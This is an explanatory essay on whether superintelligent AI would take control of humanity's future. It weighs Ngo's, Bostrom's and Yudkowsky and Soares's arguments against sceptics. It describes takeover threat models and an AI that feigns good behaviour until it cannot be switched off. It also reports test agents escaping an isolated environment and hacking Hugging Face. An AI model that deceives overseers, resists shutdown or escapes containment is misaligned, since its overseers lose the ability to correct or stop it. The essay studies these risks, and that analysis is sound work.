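# Losing control of the future to more intelligent AI, and the chance of a good outcome

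## What losing control of the future would mean

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a lasting state in which AI systems, not humans, decide the main course of events, whether it came suddenly or gradually. The debate is mostly about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking useful for getting things done. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Lawmakers have since taken up the subject. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list a Californian statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the texts that call for developers to assess the risk.

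The best-known argument for this worry compares humans with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but humans decide what happens to them, and a common explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If so, an AI more intelligent than humans would have the same power over us. Richard Ngo named this the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the "gorilla problem". He told the NZ Herald that apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

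The argument contains two claims, that AI would end up in charge and that this would be bad. Someone can accept either and reject the other, so it helps to have separate words and separate probabilities for each.

### Control, and ways to lose it

Control over the future is the ability to decide which long-term future comes about, even against opposition. Gorillas don't have it, because they can make decisions such as where to sleep only as long as no human wants the land. Humans have it only in a loose, collective sense. No person or government controls how the century goes, and an asteroid could still determine the outcome, but no other agent on Earth can overrule us.

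Published definitions mostly concern losing control of a particular AI system, which is a smaller matter than losing control of the future. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically counts. A more serious case, though one that still left humans in control of the future, came to light in July 2026. OpenAI had lost control of agents it was testing in an isolated environment, and they had got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards.

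The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Even strict definitions differ on whether the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues found that the European code allows for recovery, while the 2025 edition of the international report described no clear path to regaining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that much of this literature never explains what control is.

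People also confuse four different outcomes. A takeover is a loss of control that AI systems deliberately bring about through force, deception or the capture of institutions. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of control that happens step by step as humans hand over work and decisions, without any AI planning it. Human extinction means that no humans are left alive, whether or not they lost control first. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, so calling something an existential catastrophe is partly a value judgement.

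*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the 2025 international report's distinction between "active" and "passive" scenarios, which roughly match takeover and gradual disempowerment. In active scenarios, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive ones, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competitors do or because they trust the systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control and adds that humans might cause it deliberately by releasing highly agentic systems.

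Four invented cases show how far the outcomes can come apart.

| Invented case | Who decides afterwards | Are humans alive? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power by deception, then give people long, free and comfortable lives | AI, after a takeover | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Firms and governments delegate until nobody can take the decisions back, and people live on in poverty | AI, after gradual disempowerment | Yes | Probably |
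| A few rulers with obedient AI set up a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow | Humans | Yes | Yes |
| A war with engineered pathogens kills everyone, and the machines stop soon after | Nobody | No | Yes |

The second case is close to what many pessimists describe. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), humans could permanently lose control without going extinct, and instead live in a dystopia or be completely marginalised. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, record the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy saying that humans might survive but live like animals in a zoo. Stix and colleagues use a scale that runs from small deviations, through losses of control that people can still contain, to a "strict" level that is permanent and maximally severe, which they illustrate with human extinction.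 A permanent loss of control with everybody still alive has no obvious place on this scale, and they leave human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain.

The tyranny in the third row involves no rogue AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than a system escaping its makers. He thinks people have often dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, and that this is a mistake. If he is right, keeping humans in control is not enough for a good future.

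### Priors, conditional probabilities and a formula

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence about it. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor knows 2 in 100 patients who come in with a cough have pneumonia. Her prior for the next coughing patient is 2%, and she raises or lowers that estimate after listening to the patient's chest. The earlier patients are her reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their frequencies can serve as its prior.

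For superintelligence, it's much less clear which past cases are similar enough. Two candidates are encounters between more and less intelligent species and new technologies that frightened people, but they support different conclusions. When no reference class seems to fit, some people fall back on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. The answer then depends on how one lists the possibilities. A good outcome gets 50% if the list is "good" and "bad", but only a third if it is "good", "mediocre" and "terrible".

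A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another has happened. The chance that a particular house burns down this year is tiny, but it is much higher if the kitchen is already on fire. Similarly, someone can think a good future is very unlikely if humans lose control and still be optimistic overall, because they don't expect humans to lose control.

The following formula puts the pieces together:

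P(good) = P(kept) × P(good if kept) + P(lost) × P(good if lost)

P(lost) is the probability that humans lose control to AI, and P(kept) is the probability that they do not. Because the two add up to 1, "kept" includes futures like the pathogen war, where humans destroy themselves and no AI takes over.

Take some invented numbers: a 50% chance of losing control, a 70% chance of a good future if humans keep it, and a 20% chance if they lose it. Imagine 100 possible futures. Humans keep control in 50 of them, and 35 of those are good. Humans lose control in the other 50, and 10 of those are good. That makes 45 good futures out of 100:

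0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, or 45%

If only the last figure changes, from 20% to 50%, then 25 of the futures without human control are good instead of 10, and the total rises to 60%.

The last figure matters more when P(lost) is higher. If the chance of losing control were only 10%, the same change would raise P(good) from 65% to 68%. At 90%, it would raise it from 25% to 52%. So the figure should matter a great deal to anyone who thinks humans will probably lose control, and a rough estimate is enough for anyone who thinks that very unlikely. If a good future were equally probable whether or not humans lost control, P(lost) would not affect P(good).

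One can also split the second half of the formula by how control is lost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 50% chance of losing control consists of a 30% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of gradual disempowerment. If the chance of a good future is 10% after takeover and 35% after gradual disempowerment, the two cases contribute 3 and 7 percentage points. The total is still 10 points, and the earlier 20% is the weighted average of two quite different situations.

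This is why a single probability of "doom" is so uninformative. One person could reach a 45% chance of a good outcome by the route above. Another could reach the same figure by thinking that humans have only a 10% chance of losing control, that the future would certainly be bad if they did, and that it would have a 50% chance of being bad if they didn't. The first person has much more reason to work on AI systems' goals, and the second should probably worry more about human politics.

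### Good by what standard?

None of these figures has a definite meaning until someone says what "good" is. At least three standards are in play.

- Good for people now alive: they get long, free and pleasant lives.
- Good by human values: the future contains the things that people care about, or would care about after reflection, whoever is around to enjoy them.
- Good by any defensible values: a civilisation of strange minds with concerns that no human has ever had could still qualify, if some reasonable ethical outlook would endorse it.

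If AI systems displaced humans by force within a few decades and then filled the galaxy with happy conscious minds, the outcome would be a disaster for people now alive. By human values it would be mixed, depending on how much weight happiness gets relative to humanity's survival. By the broadest standard it might be a very good future. If AI systems instead kept every living person safe and content until death, but allowed no more births and did nothing worthwhile with the universe afterward, people now alive would do well, except those who wanted children. By the other two standards, almost everything of value would be lost.

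The podcast guests in the study by Truong and colleagues split in this way. Four found it hopeful that machines could carry Earth's life and legacy into space even if biological humans die out. Two others made a similar forecast, that machines will outlast humans over cosmic time, but theirs appears among the study's pessimistic arguments. One guest thought extinction by AI less bad than extinction by disease because the AI might go on to do something interesting. Another two held that value may depend on consciousness, and that a world without conscious minds would then be worthless. If so, we can't apply the third standard to a future full of AI systems without first knowing whether they have experiences.

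In the worked example, a person might put P(good if lost) at 5% by the first standard and 50% by the third. With everything else fixed, P(good) is 37.5% by the first standard and 60% by the third, though in practice P(good if kept) would shift too. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give estimates this far apart because they use different standards for a good outcome.

### Three views

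The most pessimistic of the main views is that a more intelligent AI would take control and the future would go badly. This view relies on two ideas. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match what its makers, or people in general, want. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as having resources and staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. A second view is that greater intelligence would not bring control, so P(lost) is low. A third is that the future could be good even without humans in control, so P(good if lost) is higher than the pessimists think.

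All three come up on the podcast. Twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would override or displace humanity. Five argued that AI has no evolved drive to dominate and so no motive to threaten anyone. Four thought a truly intelligent system would be too wise to single-mindedly pursue one catastrophic goal, and three thought AI systems might protect us out of curiosity or indifference.

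Truong and colleagues studied where such arguments first diverge, posting a first analysis in December 2025 and a larger one in September 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and value judgements. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the roots of each disagreement, meaning the conflicts that did not depend on an earlier one. On existential risk, the larger analysis compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, and the models classified the conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 of them. Forecasts and claims about causes and effects made up about two-thirds of the roots. Value judgements made up 11.1%, about five percentage points less than expected from their share of the premises.

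So the disagreement seems to be mostly about how the world works, which is encouraging because evidence can bear on it. But the figure for values may be too low. In the first version, speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models had to fill them in. Truong and colleagues take this as a sign that speakers find these premises uncontroversial. That's plausible for "extinction is bad", but much less so for "a future that belongs to machines is bad". The study also labels each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, so people who expect humans to stay in control and people who would trust a superintelligence to behave well can both be labeled "optimistic".

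One of the study's examples shows how much of the argument can be about P(lost) alone. It compares Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and traces their disagreement to three sources. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add guardrails as they go, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves past the point where anything about them can be guaranteed. LeCun also thinks that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones, and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy answers both points by saying that an existential risk allows no second chance. As the study presents them, neither man's argument includes an estimate of how good the future would be if humans lost control.

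## The case that a more intelligent AI would take control and the future would go badly

The pessimists think that if anyone builds superintelligence, humans will probably lose control of the future, and that the chance of a good outcome would then be close to zero. Most of them expect AI to treat people roughly as road builders treat the anthills along the route, with indifference rather than hatred.

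### From Turing to the gorillas

The prediction is about as old as the computer. In his radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and guessing that if such machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

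In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained why AI progress might speed up. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

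Neither man said much about why the more intelligent party would end up in charge. The comparison with animals provides a reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that our fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", from *Human Compatible* (2019), is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo's second species argument followed in 2020.

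The crucial step in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* is the claim that if another "species" with greater cognitive abilities appeared, humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value.

The comparison with gorillas mostly supports the claim that a more intelligent AI would take control. Gorillas depend on us, but that doesn't determine how we treat them. Humans have destroyed much of their habitat and also pay rangers to protect them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quote, calls the argument "very far from airtight logic". But he thinks the intuition that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans" is a good one, so he still uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

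### Why not switch it off?

In another broadcast in 1951, Turing also imagined keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said we would feel greatly humbled even so.

In a 2015 talk, Bostrom replied by asking why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never flicked the off switch on humanity. They had reasons to, and humans do have an off switch, which he located by putting his hands to his throat. It didn't help them because humans are intelligent opponents who foresee threats and plan around them. A superintelligence would be much better at this than we are.

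The worry is that an AI with a goal can work out that it won't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. It can also work out what would make its operators do that, such as disobedience or a suspicious test result. It would then behave well for as long as they could stop it, and act against them only once they couldn't. If that's right, good behaviour while humans are in charge is weak evidence of how the AI will behave afterwards, and people may never see a need to switch it off while they still can.

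One weakness of the comparison is that chimpanzees didn't build us. AI developers, unlike chimpanzees, can look inside what they build, test it in isolation, and decide which versions to keep, so they start from a much better position. Bostrom argues that this advantage shrinks as the AI gets better at predicting how developers will use it. His argument applies only to an AI that has some reason to avoid being stopped, which instrumental convergence is meant to provide.

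### Ngo's four premises

Ngo gave the argument a form in which people can disagree with one part at a time. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

1. People build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals are misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would find undesirable and that conflict with what we want.
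4. The development of such AIs leads to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Richard Ngo is most confident that people will build the AIs. In a 2022 podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that developers could within decades use as much computing power as a human brain, or even as all human brains combined. Neural networks, the brain-inspired software behind modern AI, have improved for some 70 years as people gave them more computing power, with relatively few big changes to the methods. Ngo thinks one would need a specific reason to expect them to stay much less efficient than brains.

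Ngo also thinks it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another, even without a precise definition of intelligence. Size is vague in the same way, since one thing can be taller than another but narrower or lighter, yet some machines are clearly bigger than humans. To show what greater intelligence might do, he imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times faster, so that they do 500 years of thinking in six months. He admits that they would find it much harder to interact with the outside world, which is a serious handicap for research that depends on slow experiments.

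Ngo is least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. An agent in his sense understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, chooses among them by their results, and cares about effects that are far away or far in the future. It also sticks to one plan without internal conflict and adapts the plan when circumstances change. These traits are matters of degree. For example, a satnav that reroutes drivers around a traffic jam chooses by results to a limited extent, but it has no large-scale goals.

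*AGI safety from first principles* argues that an AI won't develop goals and the ability to plan just by becoming intelligent enough. Its training has to favour them. A language model might answer questions no human can answer and still have no goals of its own. But the report expects that training often will favour these traits, because systems that plan ahead do better in complicated environments. Companies will also want them, since an AI doing a chief executive's job would have to weigh the consequences of its decisions over years or decades. An AI's goals could also extend beyond the conditions in which they formed, as human goals have. Evolution never selected people for caring about what happens in several centuries, but some people do.

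The commercial part of this has held up well. Companies now sell AI agents that do long tasks with little supervision, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could evidently plan. But the second species argument requires AIs to want something for the world as a whole, which is different from carrying out a long task.

Ngo argues that an AI could end up misaligned because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Developers choose what to reward, but the AI may end up wanting something else that happened to earn the same reward. For instance, an AI rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere. How often this would happen is an open question. In an online debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he was uncertain "over a broad range of possibilities" about how hard alignment would be, and that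 some of the evidence from the previous decade suggested it would be easier than people had thought.

The last premise is that misaligned AIs would gain control. Ngo expects them to do so through better thinking, technology and coordination, but says this depends on how fast AI develops, how well people understand the systems and how tightly they restrict them, and how well humans cooperate. He told Filan that the world took decades to start taking global warming seriously, and that even the coronavirus took months or years to change people's thinking. AI might improve faster than that.

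In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident that much more intelligent AIs will arrive, then that they will gain control, then that they will be misaligned, and least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. His confidence in each premise assumes that the premises before it in the argument are true. So he is claiming that AI would probably take control if it were superintelligent and had large-scale goals that conflicted with ours, which is a weaker claim than that AI will probably take control.

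Some invented numbers in his order show why this matters. Suppose the four premises get 95%, 50%, 60% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it. Then the chance that all four hold is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.228, or about 23%

Someone can think that each step is at least 50% likely and still expect at least one of them to be false. Even so, a 23% chance that they are all true would be an excellent reason to worry.

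Ngo's main doubt is that he may have relied too much on thinking of AIs as if they were people. He sees no obvious way to avoid this. We expect advanced AI to matter because human intelligence mattered so much, but humans also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and he thinks we wouldn't have achieved much without it. Anyone who reasons from the human case has to decide whether AI would have something like that drive.

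### Could a very intelligent AI want something stupid?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could want to cure diseases or to make as many paperclips as possible. Pessimists use the thesis to answer people who expect a superintelligence to be too wise to have a catastrophic goal.

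The reasoning is that knowing how to get things is different from wanting particular things. A doctor and a poisoner may know the same pharmacology. A chess program's ability to look many moves ahead is just as useful if a programmer makes it prefer losing positions to winning ones. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips wouldn't discover through further thought that this goal is stupid, because "stupid" here means bad at serving human goals. It might understand that humans disapprove, and use this knowledge to predict when they will interfere.

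Some philosophers would object that there are moral truths and that nobody can fully understand them without caring about them. If so, a sufficiently wise AI would become good. But what would make an AI dangerous is skill at prediction, planning and invention, and it isn't clear why it would need moral insight for any of these. So even if the objection is right, we can't rely on an AI acquiring that insight before it acquires power.

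The orthogonality thesis is a convincing claim about which minds are possible, but it doesn't cover which ones developers will make. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, which could make some goals much more likely than others. The thesis is a good reply to people who think intelligence alone guarantees good behaviour, but to show how likely bad behaviour is, pessimists need a further argument about how training shapes goals.

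### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known version of that argument in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title they mean literally.

The case starts from the fact that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them as engineers design a bridge. A system consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts until the system performs well. Nobody wrote these numbers, and researchers mostly can't interpret them. When a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", its developers could not delete a faulty line of code, because the behaviour came from the numbers.

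Turing had proposed something similar in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), which imagines machines that start out blank and learn from experience like children. In his 1951 talk, he wanted a schoolmaster to teach the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, without being allowed any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. Today's developers know how the training works, but they know little more than the schoolmaster would about what goals the system has learned.

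The next step in the argument is that training gives an AI goals. An AI that tries to achieve things does better on many of the measures developers use, so training favours systems that try. But it favours whatever internal drives lead to good scores, and these may not be the ones the developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, which produced people who like sweet things and who invented sweeteners with almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution rewarded would have been unlikely to predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence grown with current methods is "vanishingly unlikely" to have goals aligned with human values.

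Such an AI wouldn't care about people, but it would have uses for the energy and materials that keep them alive. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2017 blog post that AI Impacts quotes. He wrote that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose this conflict as surely as they lose at chess to Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. We can predict that Stockfish will win even though we can't predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the conflict to end in human extinction. They propose halting large-scale development of general AI everywhere, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

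Yudkowsky and Soares's argument follows steps close to Ngo's, but they are much more confident in its conclusion. Ngo claims a significant chance of disaster, while they think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

Reviewers mostly objected to this confidence. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that the book was clear but its conclusions were "hard to swallow". Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, thought the book failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, called the book thoughtful but deeply flawed, and the situation worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Clara Collier complained in *Asterisk* that the book left some premises unexplained and that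 its authors had not changed their minds enough over the years. Steven Levy of *Wired* felt the book's scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but couldn't be sure they were wrong.

The book responds to some of these objections. Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess comparison to answer people who find the scenarios bizarre, saying that the exact path is hard to predict and that their case doesn't depend on any particular one. They tell people who want more evidence that the decisive test comes only once an AI is powerful enough to win, and that nobody will be around to learn from a failure. Ian Leslie's doubt in *The Observer* that superintelligence is imminent doesn't contradict their main claim, which is about what happens if someone builds it. But he also doubted that it would probably lead to humanity's demise.

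The chess comparison is a good answer to the question of who would win, assuming that there is a contest and that the AI's advantage carries over from the board to the world. It doesn't address the earlier step about goals. Whether training on human data reliably produces goals with no place for humans depends on how training works, and the sweetener example is a single case from a different process. "Vanishingly unlikely" is a very strong claim to base on that example. A critic who thinks alignment has a 30% chance of working can accept almost everything else in the book and still reject the conclusion in its title.

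### Losing control without losing everything

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) accepts much of the argument that more intelligent AI would take control. After his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, he reflected that a tiger would have killed him. People choose pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves, but they haven't needed the same caution about intelligence, because nothing on Earth was more intelligent than humans. Smith thinks this will change within a couple of years, if it hasn't already. Even if AI systems don't think as we do, he argues, they can still surpass us, just as a submarine goes faster than any fish without paddling fins. He concludes that we will spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger", with humanity's destiny "(mostly) out of our hands".

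In another essay, *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith writes that he is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, though other things about AI do scare him. This is consistent with the troubling picture above, because humanity could be at an AI's mercy without being destroyed, just as a person who sleeps next to a tiger is at its mercy whether or not it is hungry. Someone could therefore put P(lost) at 90% and still give P(good if lost) a substantial value. They would need more than Smith's reassurance to do so, because an AI could spare humanity and still leave it with a poor future.

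*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes Carlsmith's 2021 version of the argument, which makes the same separation. One premise is that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower almost all of humanity. Another, with its own probability, is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Ngo's list doesn't end with such a premise because the bad outcome is already part of what he means by "misaligned".

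### The premises that carry the weight

The arrival of superintelligence is the part of the argument that Ngo doubts least, and Yudkowsky and Soares simply assume it in their title. The pessimistic conclusion depends mainly on five other claims:

- **Intelligence made humans dominant.** If humans rule over gorillas for some other reason, the comparison gives much less reason to expect a more intelligent AI to rule over us.
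- **The AI would have large-scale goals of its own.** Ngo is least sure of this. Without such goals, a superintelligence might be no more ambitious than a calculator, although humans could still hand control to it.
- **Developers would fail to give it goals that people endorse.** The orthogonality thesis shows only that they could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends on this claim more than on any other.
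- **It could win against people who try to stop it.** The off-switch argument and the chess comparison both support this, but neither shows how large an advantage in intelligence would be enough.
- **A future shaped by its goals would contain little of value.** The gorilla comparison gives this the least support, and Smith's position shows that a person can accept the loss of control without accepting it.

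## The case that greater intelligence would not bring control

People who doubt that a more intelligent AI would take over make four separate arguments: that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that it doesn't come with a wish to dominate, that more of it soon stops helping, and that institutions can refuse to give an AI power. Each is a reason to think P(lost) is low. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has badly weakened the argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It has also weakened the argument that more intelligence soon stops helping, but only in some fields. The arguments about domination and institutions have held up better, although neither rules out gradual disempowerment.

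### Intelligence as a box of tools

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge for its own problems. People can find food, make friends and bring up children, while computers can simulate the climate and sort millions of accounting records. He complains that people who compare us with less intelligent animals treat intelligence as a single thing that comes in larger or smaller amounts. If he's right, it makes little sense to ask when AI will exceed "human-level intelligence", because there is no single scale on which to compare AI with people.

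In an email exchange with Pinker, the political writer Richard Hanania wondered whether arguments over the g factor had led people to mistakenly imagine a single scale of intelligence for all species and machines. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is their name for the common element. But it describes how humans differ from each other, and a machine's abilities needn't go together in the same way. A pocket calculator, for example, beats everyone at multiplication but can only do arithmetic.

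Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that people use the word "smarter" to move from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and then to being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing, without arguing for either step. He points out that serious definitions of intelligence differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency at learning new skills, while Bostrom defines it roughly as the ability to find means to an end, so a system could do well by one definition and badly by the other. Brock says that anyone who makes the gorilla argument should specify what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

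That's a fair demand, but pessimists can meet it without measuring intelligence on a single scale. A superintelligence, as usually defined, would exceed humans in every ability, so nobody would have to agree on how to weight the abilities. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep acquiring abilities until it covers the full human range. One way for developers to add an ability is to pay people to be recorded doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings.

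The abilities that would matter against opponents probably include persuasion, planning, breaking into computers, inventing technology and coordinating large numbers of agents. Researchers can test some of these separately. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Brock imagines a system that is superb at selling people things they don't need to show that commercial success isn't the same as intelligence. He is right about that, but such a system would have some power over people even if we didn't call it intelligent.

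Pinker's description of the technology is the part of this argument that has aged worst. In 2019 he called each AI system an "idiot savant" that could handle only narrow problems that came with huge amounts of training data and didn't require abstract or stepwise reasoning. General-purpose models now write software, argue with experts and help to prove theorems. Their abilities are still uneven, and may stay so. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) fully expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years, but doesn't expect this to make them dramatically different in nature. With an AI like that, Brock's question about which capacities bring power would matter a great deal.

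### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker also thinks that people confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans have goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because their reasoning evolved together with those goals through natural selection, which is competitive. He knows of no law that says other intelligent systems must turn into "ruthless megalomaniacs".

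The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun make the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence with horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest. They argue that AI never went through natural selection, so it didn't need to develop a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals we give it.

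The elephants are decent evidence that an animal can be intelligent without being ambitious. Bostrom would agree, since his orthogonality thesis is that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Pinker therefore doesn't expect an intelligent AI to be malicious, but Bostrom doesn't count on it to be kind either. They disagree about whether an AI would have to want to dominate in order to be dangerous. The best reply to Pinker is that it wouldn't, because power is useful for almost any goal and an AI could seek it purely as a means.

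In the more careful story, an AI causes a disaster while pursuing a harmless goal. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they assume engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume that the machine can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant.

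The point about misunderstanding is good, and language models have strengthened it because they usually understand what people mean. But it doesn't apply to an AI that understands what its makers meant and pursues a different goal. Testing doesn't guarantee safety either. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during tests that year.

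Recent progress in AI capabilities is not evidence against the claim that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. Zador and LeCun draw a stronger conclusion from this claim, that robots will remain under our command even in the worst case, which now looks too confident. The argument also applies only to takeover, since gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI that wants to dominate.

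### When more thinking stops helping

Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, though he calls himself a novice on AI and says his confidence is "pretty low". In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) reprints, he asks how the United States could bring democracy to China. Someone with an IQ of 120 will have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He thinks the same about predicting world GDP in 2250, because he considers these problems too hard for extra intelligence to make much difference.

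A weather forecast, for example, starts from slightly wrong measurements, and the errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error doubles every two days and that forecasts are currently useful for ten days. If forecasters halve the starting error, the error takes one more doubling to reach the same size, so forecasts are useful for twelve days.

Now suppose they can halve the error by dividing the atmosphere into a grid twice as fine. They need twice as many points in each of three dimensions and twice as many time steps, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as much computation. So each two-day gain costs 16 times as much as the one before:

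useful days = 10 + 2 × log₁₆(increase in computation)

Forecasts are useful for 12 days with 16 times the computation, 14 days with 256 times, and 20 days with about a million times (16⁵). These figures are optimistic, because a finer grid doesn't improve the measurements, and errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems. A more intelligent forecaster might find a better method or a better place for the sensors, but would still face errors that keep doubling.

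Other problems take a long time to solve because they depend on slow events in the world. Pinker argues that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, which happens at the pace of events, and that running an algorithm faster doesn't speed this up. If a research project needs five months of thinking and five months of experiments, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would still take five months and about four hours. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, which would help more than thinking faster.

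Diminishing returns could also limit I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates this with runners. Suppose one generation runs the mile four seconds faster than the last, and the next improves by another two. If the gains keep halving, the total gain will never exceed eight seconds. AI systems that design better AI systems might also keep improving forever but gain little in total. Nobody knows whether their gains would shrink like this.

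Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. It also notes that elected representatives are smarter than average, but not by much, and that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. None of these examples involves superintelligence, but they suggest that many things besides intelligence matter for getting power.

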